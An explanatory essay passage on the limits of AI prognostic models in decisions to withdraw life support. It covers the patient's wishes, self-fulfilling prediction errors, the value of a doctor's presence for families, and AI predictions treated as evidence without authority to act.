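A model's accuracy matters least in deciding whether to stop treatment that keeps someone alive. Suppose a man is unconscious after a severe brain injury, and a model gives him a 10% chance of waking with serious disabilities. People differ on whether they would want to take that chance. If he has made his wishes clear, doctors should normally follow them. Otherwise, his doctors and his family or another representative have to work out what he would have wanted, under rules that differ between countries.

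The model's estimate is also unusually hard to check. Suppose it predicts that none of 100 patients will wake, but 10 would have woken with more treatment. If doctors stop treatment for all 100, every patient dies, and the model appears in the records to have been right every time. Doctors who rely on their own judgement can make the same undetected mistake, but a widely used model would repeat it in many hospitals.

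Some clinical decisions can't be reversed, and families have to live with them. In *Between the monitor and the bedside*, Schiavi (2026) worries that as AI-assisted systems become more accurate, they could displace the judgement and physical presence that families need most when the outcome is uncertain. The paper is a doctor's reflection on a composite case, so it doesn't show that families do better with a person. But a family that later doubts such a decision will want to ask somebody why it was made, and a doctor who took part can tell them what she knew and what she was unsure of.

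AI could still help by estimating the chance of recovery or finding a conversation about his wishes in old notes. A model might predict those wishes better than his daughter can. She and the doctor should take its prediction seriously if researchers have tested the model on patients who recovered enough to say what they had wanted. But the prediction would be evidence about his wishes and would not give the model authority to act on them.
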